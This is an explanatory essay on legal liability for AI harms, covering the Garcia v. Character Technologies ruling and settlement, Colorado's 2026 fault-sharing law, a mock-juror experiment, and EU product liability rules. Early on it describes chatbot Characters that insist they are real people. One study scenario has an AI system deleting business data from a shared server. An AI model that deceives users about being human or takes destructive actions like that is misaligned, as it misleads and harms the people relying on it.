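The court's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) sets out Garcia's allegations. Users of the app talk to "Characters", chatbots that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. The Characters have human mannerisms, and many insist that they are real people. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and up. Garcia's son Sewell began using it in April 2023, grew attached to one Character and became withdrawn. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app.

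Garcia claimed that the app was a defective product and that the companies had been negligent, had failed to warn of its dangers, and had deceived users. The defects she listed included the lack of age checks and of any way for users to exclude indecent content.

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a conversational model called LaMDA. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees had warned that users might read too much into a chatbot's words. The complaint alleged that Google still encouraged them to continue the work, and that the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google". Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in November 2021 to start their company.

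In May 2023 Google's cloud business began supplying the chips that ran Character Technologies' model. In return Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the model and rehired both of the start-up's founders. The deal mostly shows how close the companies were. It is weak evidence that Google supplied anything, because it gave Google access to Character Technologies' model and came five months after Sewell's death.

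If the allegations are true, Google refused to take the risk of a public chatbot under its own name but helped another firm take it. Concern for its reputation could explain the difference, and the complaint alleged that the founders set up a separate company partly to protect Google's brand. Google rejects this account. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a spokesperson says the companies are "entirely separate" and that Google did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it".

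### The app as a product

Judge Anne Conway was ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, without requiring proof, and decides whether they would support a claim.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. American courts also generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in its design, such as the lack of an age check, and not the ideas expressed in it, such as a Character's opinions. The Characters' human mannerisms are harder to classify because the company designed them but they reach the user as words.

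The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims because users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Character Technologies stressed afterwards, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that the court had not ruled on all the company's arguments.

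### Google as the maker of a component

In US law, a company that supplies a sound part is not liable merely because someone else builds it into a dangerous product. If a toy maker puts a well-made electric motor into a toy without a guard, the motor's maker does not answer for the injured fingers. The Florida rule that Conway applied, which draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, makes the supplier liable in two situations:

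- The part itself was defective and caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Conway wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. As evidence that Google took part in the design, Conway cited its cloud services, without which, according to the complaint, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". She contrasted this with an earlier case in which a seat maker had designed car seats together with the car company Saturn. The court in that case found that this was not substantial participation, because most components are designed to work within a finished product.

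This reasoning seems weaker where it relies on Google's cloud services. The same chips could run a very different chatbot, whereas a seat designed for one car seems more closely tied to that car's design. Supplying the chips also does little to show who decided that Characters should claim to be human. At trial, Garcia would probably have needed evidence of what Google's engineers contributed to the app.

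Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Such a claim requires substantial assistance and actual knowledge of the wrong, so a careless or even reckless failure to notice it is not enough. Conway thought Google's internal research into LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that it knew of the wrong. She also noted that Google had tailored its cloud services to the start-up's needs, whereas routine services open to everyone would not have counted as substantial assistance.

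In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that the court could not yet consider what either company had done about the concerns since 2021. If Google believed they had been dealt with, the inference that it knew of a defect could fail. That objection seems right, because knowing in 2021 that people might read too much into LaMDA's words is not the same as knowing that a different company's app was defective two years later.

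### Three invented suppliers

Suppose a start-up sells a companion chatbot without checking users' ages, and a teenager comes to harm after the chatbot insists it is human. The model's supplier could be liable, depending on what it did for the start-up.

| What the supplier does | Its most likely route to liability | What the claimant would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Only sells access to the model | Defective component | The model itself was defective and caused the harm |
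| Tunes the model for the start-up | Defective component | The tuned model was defective and caused the harm |
| Helps design the app | Participation in design | Building the model into the app made the app defective, even if the model was sound |

A supplier that only sells access would not be responsible for the missing age check. But it is hard to decide what counts as a defect in a general model. The model behind the teddy bear Kumma, for example, was arguably sound until FoloToy put it in a toy. Safeguards that weaken during long conversations are easier to call a defect, because every product built on the model can inherit the weakness.

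If the supplier had tuned the model on dialogues in which the chatbot claims to be a person, the claimant could argue that the supplier created the defect. The supplier would reply that it built what the customer ordered. The car seat case suggests that a supplier does not become a participant in the whole design just by tailoring a part, but this argument would not help the supplier if the tuned model was itself defective. Such a claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss.

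A supplier faces the greatest legal risk if its engineers helped plan the app's launch without an age check. A sound model would not protect it, but help with something unrelated, such as speeding up replies, should not make it liable.

These predictions rest largely on one trial judge's reading of Florida law, which other courts don't have to follow. The European Union has its own rules for component makers, and Colorado has a statute on how parties share fault.

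### The settlement and the bankruptcy

More families sued both companies in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). The next month, Character Technologies barred teenagers from talking to its chatbots. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) links the decision to lawsuits and regulatory pressure. The company had previously tolerated more risk to teenagers, but it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed to the change.

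In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas (MLex, *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents*, 2026). The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the loss Google bore. Calvert expects much more litigation over the questions left open (*Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, 2026).

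Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The lawsuits were probably not the main cause, because the company spent about $7 million a month on computing from January to August, while its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million.

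On 2 December the company announced the winning bids for its assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. State attorneys general had asked for any sale to address child safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Accounts of users under 18 will not pass to the new owner.

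The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A family with an unpaid claim would therefore generally have to join other creditors in seeking payment from what remains of the old company. The two bids together would cover about ten claims of $5 million if nobody else took a share. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem, and it makes a solvent supplier such as Google much more valuable as a defendant. It also weakens the indemnities that customers give under developers' standard contracts.

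To save money, Character Technologies had moved from building its own models to retraining models with public weights. The developers of those models may have had no dealings with the company. Conway's order does not settle whether publishing a model for anyone to download counts as supplying a component.

### How liability changes a supplier's behaviour

A supplier that may have to pay for harm in other firms' products has a reason to fix faults those products share. Under the square-root formula, a developer whose share of the loss rises from 1% to 4% halves its tolerated rate. The supplier also has a reason to turn away reckless customers and to ask whether a customer has enough money or insurance to pay for the harm it might cause.

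But if liability depends on knowledge, a developer may prefer not to review its customers' products. Suppose it has 100 customers and could review their products for $2,000 each. One customer's app has a 10% yearly chance of leading to a $5 million claim, which the developer would have to pay in full if it were liable. If it found the problem, the developer would drop that customer and lose $50,000 in profit.

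| When the developer is liable | Expected yearly cost without reviews | Yearly cost with reviews | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if it knew of the danger | $0 | $250,000 | No reviews |
| Whether or not it knew | $500,000 | $250,000 | Reviews |

Aiding and abetting works like the first row. A developer that never asks whether its customers make products for children is less likely to have the actual knowledge that such a claim requires. This knowledge requirement would give OpenAI another reason not to screen toy makers, in addition to those it already had, such as the cost.

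Liability for a defective component is closer to the second row, because strict product liability does not depend on what the maker knew. Staying ignorant would not protect a developer whose model was itself defective. Ignorance helps more when the model is sound and the danger comes from how a customer uses it. Those are also the cases in which the developer would learn most by asking the customer.

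The rule on participation in design creates a similar problem. A developer that reviews a customer's safety plan and suggests changes might prevent an injury, but its review gives a claimant evidence that it helped design the product. A cautious lawyer could advise the developer to send the customer a manual and stay out of design meetings. Courts could reduce this problem by distinguishing advice that made a product safer from decisions that made it dangerous. The Florida rule would allow this distinction, since it requires the integration to have caused the defect.

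Internal safety research also carries legal risk, because Conway relied on Google's own research to infer that the company might have known of the danger. A company that studies its model's faults and does nothing about them may be worse off in court than one that never studied them. Research is much safer when the company fixes the faults it finds, because this removes the defect and, on Goldman's argument, could also rebut a claim that the company knew of the danger.

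Some legal rules limit how far ignorance can protect a company from liability. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, note that in copyright law wilful blindness, meaning deliberately avoiding the truth, can support liability for someone else's infringement. In her negligence ruling, Conway found that the defendants could owe a duty because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. She did not require actual knowledge of a particular wrong. Under California's AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself merely by showing that the system acted autonomously (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). The law does not set how much each company should pay.

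## Colorado's 2026 law on sharing fault

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets out how an AI developer and a firm that deploys its model should divide liability when an automated decision discriminates against someone. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The 2026 law replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. That act would have required developers and deployers to "use reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The new law drops that duty, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault, and Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, notes that it also drops the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments. Legislators replaced these with duties to disclose information and, according to Holland & Knight (2026), added liability rules that the 2024 act lacked. The old duty of care somewhat resembled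 the minimum standards for both firms that worked best in the revenue-sharing game. The new law sets no such minimum, so its effect on how carefully companies behave depends largely on who pays when a decision turns out to be discriminatory.

### Which decisions and companies it covers

The law applies to software that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that helps to make decisions about people in education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. The output must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning that it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor, though a human may still make the final decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules are narrower on this point because they cover only software that substantially replaces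 human decision-making. Colorado also makes no exception for small firms.

Suppose a software company uses a general language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to choose whom to interview. The software company would ordinarily count as a deployer of the general model, but under Colorado's law it is the developer and the supermarket chain is the deployer. From here on, both words are used in the law's sense.

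The company that trained the general model may also be a developer if it designed, marketed or contracted for its model to be part of such a tool. It is not a developer if it had no actual knowledge that anyone had built the model into the tool. A general chatbot falls outside the law if nobody sells or configures it for these decisions and a usage policy prohibits that use.

### What each company must disclose

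The software company must tell the supermarket what the tool is for, which uses the company knows to be harmful, what kinds of data the tool was trained on and what its known limitations are. The company must also explain how to monitor the tool and review its output, and give notice of important updates.

The supermarket must tell applicants that software will play a part in the decision, though a prominent public notice is enough. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado hospitals are exempt from most of these duties except when they hire, but the liability rules still apply to them.

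The developer and the deployer must both keep records for at least three years. In a lawsuit, these records could be important evidence of what the developer warned about and whether the deployer heeded the warnings.

Enforcement of the disclosure duties will probably be light. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation first, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

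### xAI's lawsuit and the start date

The developer xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to overturn the 2024 act. According to the National Law Review, xAI argued that the act would make developers change their models' outputs to suit viewpoints the state preferred. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that the department alleged the act itself compelled discrimination by race and sex.

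The parties asked the court for a pause because the act was likely to be replaced. On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) barred the attorney general from enforcing the act or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, which includes SB 26-189. Once the attorney general has adopted final rules, xAI has 28 days to request an injunction. The attorney general may not pursue any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or within 14 days after the ruling. A company that ignores its disclosure duties in January may therefore never face a penalty.

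The attorney general issued draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, where business groups objected to the tight timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The draft kept the January date, but the attorney general said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date.

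The court order restrains only the attorney general. The law's liability section, § 6-1-1707, applies in discrimination suits, which people can already bring under state law without him. It could therefore cover decisions made from 1 January even if nobody is enforcing the rest of the law. A later ruling for xAI could change this, but xAI's original complaint challenged an act that no longer exists, so the company may have to write a new complaint.

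### How the law divides fault

Under § 6-1-1707, a claimant who alleges discrimination can hold the developer, the deployer or both liable, and the two pay according to their relative fault, meaning how much each contributed to the violation. For example, a software company might train a hiring tool on past decisions that favoured men, and a supermarket using the tool might ignore advice to check a sample of rejected applications. The law does not list factors for deciding how much each failing contributed, or specify whether a judge or a jury decides.

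The law also does not create any new joint and several liability, which would let the applicant collect the whole award from either company. It leaves in place any such liability that already exists under other law.

Companies cannot use contracts to undo the law's division of fault. Developers' standard terms often make the customer pay for claims against the developer, but the law voids any clause that indemnifies a company for its own part in a violation of Colorado's antidiscrimination laws. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* advises businesses to check their contracts with AI vendors for such clauses. The law also voids clauses that have the effect of an indemnity. A deployer that has paid more than its share might therefore argue that a liability cap cannot stop it from recovering the rest, though no court has considered this argument.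 Both companies may still buy insurance.

### A $1 million award

Suppose a court awards rejected applicants $1 million and assigns 70% of the fault to the software company and 30% to the supermarket. If their contract required the supermarket to cover all damages and were enforceable, the supermarket would pay its own $300,000 and reimburse the software company's $700,000. Under the new law, the software company has to pay the $700,000 itself.

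| Situation | Developer bears | Deployer bears | Applicants receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable indemnity, both solvent | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Colorado's law, both solvent | $700,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Enforceable indemnity, deployer has no money | $700,000 | $0 | $700,000 |
| Colorado's law, deployer has no money | $700,000 | $0 | $700,000 |
| Joint and several liability, deployer has no money | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

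If the supermarket is insolvent, the applicants lose $300,000 with or without the new law. If the shares of fault were reversed, they would lose $700,000. Voiding the indemnity makes no difference, because the supermarket has no money to pay the developer anyway.

Voiding the indemnity can help the applicants if the supermarket has some money but not enough to pay everyone. Suppose it has $500,000, which its creditors share in proportion to what they are owed. If the indemnity is valid, the applicants claim $300,000 and the software company claims $700,000, so the applicants get only $150,000 from the supermarket. If the indemnity is void, the software company has no claim and the applicants get their full $300,000.

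The larger benefit should be preventing harm. A developer with a full indemnity never pays, so it has no reason to take care. Without the indemnity, each company pays for its own carelessness, much as under the negligence rule described earlier. In Shavell's accident example, the total cost is 14 if only the party with the cheaper precaution takes care, and 11 if both do.

Fault will be harder to divide in discrimination cases, because some claims succeed without proof that anyone was careless. The developer will also probably raise its price to cover the new risk. But the higher price won't weaken its incentive to prevent violations, because it keeps whatever it saves by preventing them.

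### The advantage of a narrow intended use

A developer is not liable under § 6-1-1707 if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer did not intend, document, market, advertise, configure or contract for. The language Polis released before the bill passed had a similar division, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). This rule makes sense in clear cases. If the supermarket used an applicant-ranking tool to decide which employees to dismiss, the software company would have had no reason to test it for that use.

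But the defence also gives developers a reason to document as few uses as possible. Suppose the software company's manual states that a trained manager must review every application before rejecting it. The supermarket receives 5,000 applications and automatically rejects the 4,000 with the lowest rankings. The software company could argue that this was not a documented use, even if it knew that no customer with so many applicants would read them all. If the argument succeeded, the company would pay nothing instead of $700,000. The ban on indemnities also does not apply to unintended uses if the developer has supplied the information the law requires, so the supermarket might have to pay the software company's legal costs as well.

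The law's wording limits this tactic. A developer that markets a use can be liable for it, whatever the terms of its contract. If its sales staff had promised that the tool would cut 5,000 applications to a shortlist within minutes, or its engineers had set the tool to reject applicants automatically, the manual would be a poor defence. Buyers may also avoid a tool whose manual rules out the main use they want it for. A large supermarket chain could insist that the contract name its intended use, but a small shop that accepts standard terms could not.

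Dividing fault brings the rates of discrimination that a developer and its customers will tolerate closer together when the developer openly sells its tool for the decision in question. A developer with a full indemnity could tolerate far more discrimination than its customers, but the new law makes it bear part of the loss. The old gap would return if a court accepted a manual that defined the tool's uses narrowly.

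The law also covers only one kind of harm. If the hiring tool leaked applicants' medical records, a contract that put the whole cost on the supermarket would still stand, apart from any limits in other laws. The standard terms that leave a travel agency to pay for its chatbot's bad advice would also stand. A developer might sensibly respond by increasing its testing only for bias.

### How mock jurors assign percentages

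Relative fault gives companies the right incentives only if the people who divide it can turn conduct into percentages with some consistency. In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, reported an experiment on this with 199 American adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant judged two of four invented cases:

- A criminal clones a voice from online videos and fakes a kidnapping.
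- A man passes on an AI's weight-loss plan to a friend with kidney problems.
- An editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaks it.
- An AI system deletes business data from a shared server.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company that deployed it. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned some legal rules for turning percentages into payments and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

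About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. When they could no longer do so, they often shifted some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed it. This happened in 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI. Some of the shift was everyone's share growing in proportion, but in 26 responses the victim's or user's share grew by more than that.

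Three participants judging the leaked manuscript all began by assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their second answers differed widely. The last column applies those answers to a $1 million loss, with each company or person paying only its own share.

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Deployer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $550,000 |
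| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $470,000 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $300,000 |

Participants were much better at ranking the parties than at measuring their fault. They had answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it, and could have prevented it. When a participant's answers counted more against one party than another, the participant assigned that party at least as much fault as the other 84% of the time. But when the answers for two parties were identical, the participant gave them shares of fault within 10 percentage points of each other ($100,000 in a $1 million case) only 37% of the time.

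Nguyen and colleagues also tested rules under which a small change in percentage has a large effect on payment. Under one rule, a victim with any fault recovers nothing, and under another, a victim with 50% or more of the fault recovers nothing. Joint and several liability can make a defendant with 1% of the fault pay the other defendant's share too, though some states apply it only to defendants with at least 51%. Jurors who know the threshold might adjust their findings to get the payment they want.

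Participants who had learned one of these rules rarely moved a share across its threshold. They did so in 10 of 258 responses, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had learned only proportional rules. No single rule had a statistically significant effect, but with all four combined, findings on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points (plausible range 0.3 to 7.6). Some of the changes look deliberate. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, and another lowered the victim's from 50% to 49%. Those who explained themselves usually offered a new argument about the facts and did not mention the money. The test was weaker for the rule that bars a victim with any fault, because only 23% of the relevant responses started close enough to its threshold.

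Colorado's law adds no threshold of its own, so inconsistent fault percentages are the greater worry. They matter less to a developer that faces many suits, because high and low findings will roughly cancel out. A supermarket that faces one suit in ten years can't rely on this averaging and may settle a weak claim rather than risk a high finding. A consistent bias would not cancel out, even over many suits. If juries regularly gave a developer 50% of the fault when its conduct deserved 70%, the square-root formula implies that the developer would tolerate about 18% more harmful output.

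The experiment cannot show whether such a bias exists between developers and deployers, because none of its cases included a separate developer. Nguyen and colleagues leave the division of fault between the companies to their contracts, which Colorado has banned in discrimination cases. None of the experiment's cases involved discrimination, and participants answered alone, without the lawyers' arguments and group discussion that might steady a real jury's figures. Colorado's claimants are safer than the experiment's victims in one respect, since the new law gives courts no new power to reduce an award for the claimant's own fault.

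Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. They accept that this could burden smaller firms and slow innovation. In the example of the insolvent supermarket, the software company would have to cover the missing $300,000. If both companies were solvent, the applicants could collect the full $1 million from either one, and an erratic split of fault would affect only what the companies owed each other.

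## The European Union's product liability and AI rules

Under Colorado's law, people who suffer discrimination generally lose part of their award if one of the two liable companies cannot pay. The European Union will soon make the other company cover the shortfall, but only for injuries and property damage, not discrimination. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was careful. If a defective model makes an app dangerous, an injured user can recover the whole loss from either the app's maker or the model's developer.

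The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that first reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. (The original wording was "after 9 December", but the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports a correction.) Older products stay under the old rules, though Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules. A chatbot released in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules when its maker replaces the model behind it. A routine upgrade might not count, because the directive's default test requires both a change not foreseen in the first risk assessment and a new, different or greater danger.

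### What counts as a product and a defect

Under the directive, a deployer that builds an app is the app's manufacturer, and the developer is the manufacturer of a component. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's phone or on a remote server, so the directive also covers a developer that only sells access to its model.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If a company builds such software into its own product, that company is liable for the software's defects and the original author is not. A firm like Nabla could therefore be solely liable for a fault in a freely downloaded model such as Whisper. But the directive can treat free supply as commercial, so a claimant could argue that a company like OpenAI releases free models as part of its business and is not exempt.

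A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and whether it can keep learning after release. Warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. This weakens the standard terms under which developers supply outputs "as is" and leave others to check them.

The directive sets no acceptable error rate, so courts will have to decide how often a health app can be wrong before it counts as defective. They cannot find a product defective merely because a better one exists.

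### Which losses it leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table applies these limits to harms like those described earlier, assuming the claimant can prove a defect.

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient is injured after a scribe invents an allergy | Yes |
| A chatbot causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
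| An agent deletes someone's family photographs, and there is no backup | Yes |
| An agent deletes a company's records | No, because the data are professional |
| A traveller loses the price of a holiday after bad advice | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A hiring tool discriminates against an applicant | No |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. They will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. Those who lose money can still sue under other national laws, but they usually have to prove a breach of contract or fault.

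### How far countries have enacted it

EU governments must write a directive into national law before people can rely on it against a company. By August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to both Reed Smith and Covington (2025), which updated its list that month. Reed Smith counted 12 more countries with draft laws and seven that had taken first steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

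Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along of the rest and aimed to finish in the autumn. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria still had no bill before parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person will probably have to rely on the old law for a while, although national courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

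The directive generally forbids countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules than its own, but it leaves them some choices. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Finland will continue to deny them that defence, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products.

### A claim over medical advice

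A hypothetical start-up in Lithuania launches a health app in January 2027, using a large American developer's model. A customer asks whether she can take a cold remedy with her usual painkiller, and the app tells her she can. Both medicines contain paracetamol, and the overdose damages her liver, causing losses of €400,000.

She can sue the start-up, which is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own work. She can also sue the developer if the model was defective and made the app defective. If a pharmacy chain offers the app under its own name, the chain counts as a manufacturer too. Because the developer is outside the EU, she may also have a claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

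The start-up might first argue that the answer was only information, which the directive does not count as a product. But the directive's examples of information are the contents of e-books and media files, while it lists AI systems as software. She would do best to challenge the app's design, such as its failure to check for duplicate ingredients. Judge Conway made a similar distinction between design and ideas in the Character.AI case. This design argument should work against an app sold for health questions, but it is less certain to work against a general chatbot.

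She must then prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Her medical records should establish the damage, and the saved conversation should establish what the app told her. The defect is harder to prove, because one wrong answer does not show how often the app makes such mistakes. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, while protecting trade secrets. The court can also presume some of what she has to prove.

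| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | Defect |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

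The last presumption will probably matter most for AI. A claimant has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, but she does not have to explain how the system works or why its workings make her case hard to prove. The companies can rebut any of these presumptions. Draft laws in Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording for how difficult the case must be to prove, and Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows that. A business group, the European Justice Forum, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

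The developer is also not liable if the defect came from the app's design or from the start-up's instructions. This defence resembles the American rule protecting the maker of a sound component. The developer could argue, for example, that its model was safe enough for general use and that the start-up should have added a database of medicines. If that argument succeeds, the model is not considered defective, and the start-up alone is liable for the defective app.

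The developer could also argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence is judged against the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the developer knew. So, unlike under the American rule on aiding and abetting, a developer gains nothing by declining to study its own model. The defence would be hard to establish anyway, because developers have known for years that models give confident wrong answers.

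A court may reduce the award if the customer was careless, for example by ignoring a warning on the packet, but not because a third party also contributed to the harm.

### Whether the app maker can recover from the developer

If both companies are liable, their liability for the €400,000 is joint and several. No contract can limit what they owe her, and national law cannot cap it. A company that has paid her can then seek a contribution from the other under national law (a right of recourse).

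The ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person, so it does not by itself remove a liability cap between the two companies. Suppose the start-up pays €50,000 a year for the model, the contract caps the developer's liability at that amount, and national law would otherwise assign 60% of the loss to the developer.

| Situation | Developer bears | Start-up bears |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up pays the customer, and the cap does not apply | €240,000 | €160,000 |
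| Start-up pays the customer, and the cap applies | €50,000 | €350,000 |
| Developer pays the customer, and the start-up's indemnity is valid | €0 | €400,000 |
| Start-up has no money | €400,000 | €0 |

The start-up has two arguments against the cap. The first is that a clause limiting claims under the contract does not cover a right of recourse that comes from statute. The second relies on the directive's exception for small software makers, which allows a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product to agree in the contract not to seek recourse from that firm. The start-up could argue that this exception would be unnecessary if large developers could obtain the same protection.

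The developer would reply that the directive leaves recourse to national law. That seems the stronger reading, so the cap will probably be enforceable unless national contract law treats it as unfair.

The exception applies to software makers that, together with the companies they are linked to, have fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. It could help a small specialist that sells a diagnostic model to a large maker of medical equipment, though an injured patient could still sue the specialist directly.

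Even with the cap, joint liability makes the developer more careful, because some customers will be insolvent. In the second row of the table, the developer bears an eighth of the loss, so its tolerated rate under the square-root formula is about 2.6 times the start-up's. If the start-up has a one-in-five chance of having no money, the developer's expected share rises to 30%, and the ratio falls to about 1.5.

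### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company had breached a duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output, but the claimant would still have had to show fault. The directive would have applied to companies that use AI as well as those that make it, and it would have helped some people not covered by the product rules, such as a job applicant who suffers discrimination. It would not have compensated losses that national law does not cover.

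The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. The Act may prevent some harm, but it is a weak substitute for compensation because victims receive none of the fines that regulators collect.

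### How the AI Act divides duties

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses another set of terms. A "provider" develops an AI system or general-purpose model and markets it under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system in its work. The start-up behind the health app is a provider, and a clinic that adopted the app would be a deployer.

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to give documentation to companies that build on them. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties. It must also cover the model's intended tasks, its usage policy and the kinds of data used to train it. Free and open-source models are mostly exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

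The documentation helps, but it would not show how often the model is wrong about painkillers, so the start-up still has to test that itself.

The heaviest duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. These include tools for hiring and AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

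- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A supermarket that configures a general chatbot to rank job applicants could fall under the last of these. The chatbot's original provider must then supply information and technical help. But under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider could avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. That exemption rewards a narrow description of the product, much as Colorado's defence for unintended uses does.

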